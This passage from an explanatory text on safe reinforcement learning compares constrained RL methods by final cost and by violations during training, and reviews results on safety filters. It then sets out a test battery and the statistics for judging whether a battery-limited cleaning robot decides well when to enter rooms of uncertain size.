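| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

SB-TRPO, the paper's own method, requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible in that step, which leaves some freedom to improve reward. It is a reasonable compromise between reward and safety on this task, but almost a third of its episodes still include a violation.

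The share of episodes without a violation is a better measure than average cost when one violation is unacceptable. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 17 would satisfy the usual limit of 25, although 21% of its episodes include a violation. Those episodes must have an average cost of about 80.

These figures are for the policy at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration outside the scope of their work because they assume training happens where violations are safely contained.

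Tomilin and colleagues measured both. They trained each method ten times on each task, for 500 million steps per run, and reported violations during training for four methods. In one task, a human-shaped robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and the cost limit was again 25.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Exceeded the limit during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
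| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes, but by less than PPO-Lagrangian |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods look safe in the final results, but three of them broke the constraint while learning. FOCOPS stayed within it but hardly learned the task. On two other tasks, pushing a block and driving in a circle, all four methods clearly exceeded the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first had to discover which behaviour was unsafe.

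On two further tasks, none of the four ever exceeded the limit. But ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, also finished within the limit on those tasks, so the results don't show that the four were cautious. A tester should always include a deliberately reckless agent for comparison, because a test that such an agent can pass is too easy.

No method was best overall. In 24 cases, covering eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit 96% of the time but earned the highest safe reward in only two cases. P3O earned the highest safe reward in eight cases but finished within the limit only 71% of the time. Agents that learned from camera images instead of direct measurements earned less and had more trouble meeting the limit. This matters for a real robot, which may have only a camera to detect what is behind a door.

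Tomilin and colleagues also found that a few training runs can make a method look more reliable than it is. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results, but 17 more runs revealed much greater variation.

Among recent methods, safety filters, which replace an action if it would lead to danger, have the best record of avoiding violations during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports tests with the Car robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One filter simulated taking each proposed action and then trying to stop the car safely, and it allowed the action only if the simulated stop succeeded. It had no violations in five training runs on either task, and the agent's final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods. Another filter, which needed less computation and relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations,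 but fewer than either CPO, a standard constrained method, or SAC, an ordinary method whose only safeguard was ending the episode after a violation.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn a task without violations once it has a reliable filter. However, the filters were trained earlier in a simulator, and the count excludes violations from that stage. The method also depends on the car being safe once it stops. Once the must-finish robot enters the large room, stopping no longer keeps it safe, so its filter would have to work at the door.

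### A test for the room robot

The must-finish robot needs a test of that decision. Suppose it trained in simulated rooms of 10 to 120 square metres. The tester can give it a second battery that the robot can't measure or use. If the ordinary battery runs out, the tester records a stranding and uses the second one to drive the robot home.

| Situation | What the tester arranges | Right decision |
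|---|---|---|
| Familiar sizes | 20 to 60 m², with accurate readings | Look, then enter |
| Close to the limit | 75, 79, 81 and 90 m², with a floor plan and a clear way back | Enter only the first two |
| Beyond the training range | 150 and 200 m², with a floor plan | Clean the hall |
| Sensor that errs | One reading in ten wrong at random, and a mirror at some doors that makes every reading wrong | Check from another position or ask before entering |
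| Blocked way back | In one trial in ten, the usual route closes after the robot enters, and the detour uses 25 units instead of 10 | Enter only if the room is at most 65 m² |
| No evidence | Sensor switched off and nobody to ask | Clean the hall |

The designer should know in advance that the route may close, because otherwise they can't design the robot to handle that risk. The tester should shuffle the situations, run them both during and after training, and switch off learning for the final count.

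The tester should also score the decision separately from the result. If the robot enters with no evidence and the room turns out to be small, it earns 20 points, but entering was still a mistake because the same choice would strand it at one door in five.

A robot that enters rooms without checking them first goes in about as often with its sensor off as with it on, or ignores readings of "large". In a random mix of rooms, it gets stranded in about 20% of them. A robot that never enters has a perfect safety record but earns exactly 10 points per job, even when the floor plan shows a room of 20 square metres.

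A robot can keep taking readings after it has enough evidence to satisfy its own limit on risk. Testers can detect this by counting the readings and measuring the charge left when the robot decides. If each reading uses 2 units of charge, the sixteenth leaves the robot with too little to enter the 50-square-metre room without getting stuck.

A robot that trusts a wrong prior is harder to detect, because its choices look sensible given what it believes. The tester should record the risk that the robot predicts each time it enters a room, and compare the total with the number of strandings. If it enters 50 rooms with a predicted risk of 2% each, the predicted total is one stranding. If those predictions were right, four or more strandings would happen less than 2% of the time, so seeing that many is strong evidence that the robot's belief is wrong.

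A robot with too pessimistic a prior can look like one that would never enter. To tell them apart, the tester can give the robot three free, independent readings of "not large". A robot that initially believed 60% of rooms were large should now put the risk at about 0.2% and go in. If it still refuses, either its risk limit is below that or it isn't using the evidence.

If the owner wants fewer than 1 stranding in 1,000 jobs, one or two readings of "not large" before each entry are not enough. If sensor errors are independent, a robot that requires three such readings in a row strands itself in 0.02% of rooms. It would still have a 45% chance of at least one stranding in a test of 600 large rooms. A test of about 1,260 large rooms that allowed up to two strandings would support the same claim, and this robot would pass it about 87% of the time. Requiring three readings would also make the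 robot turn away from 27% of the rooms it could safely clean. It would earn an average of 22.4 points per room before the cost of looking, compared with 27 for a robot with the floor plan.
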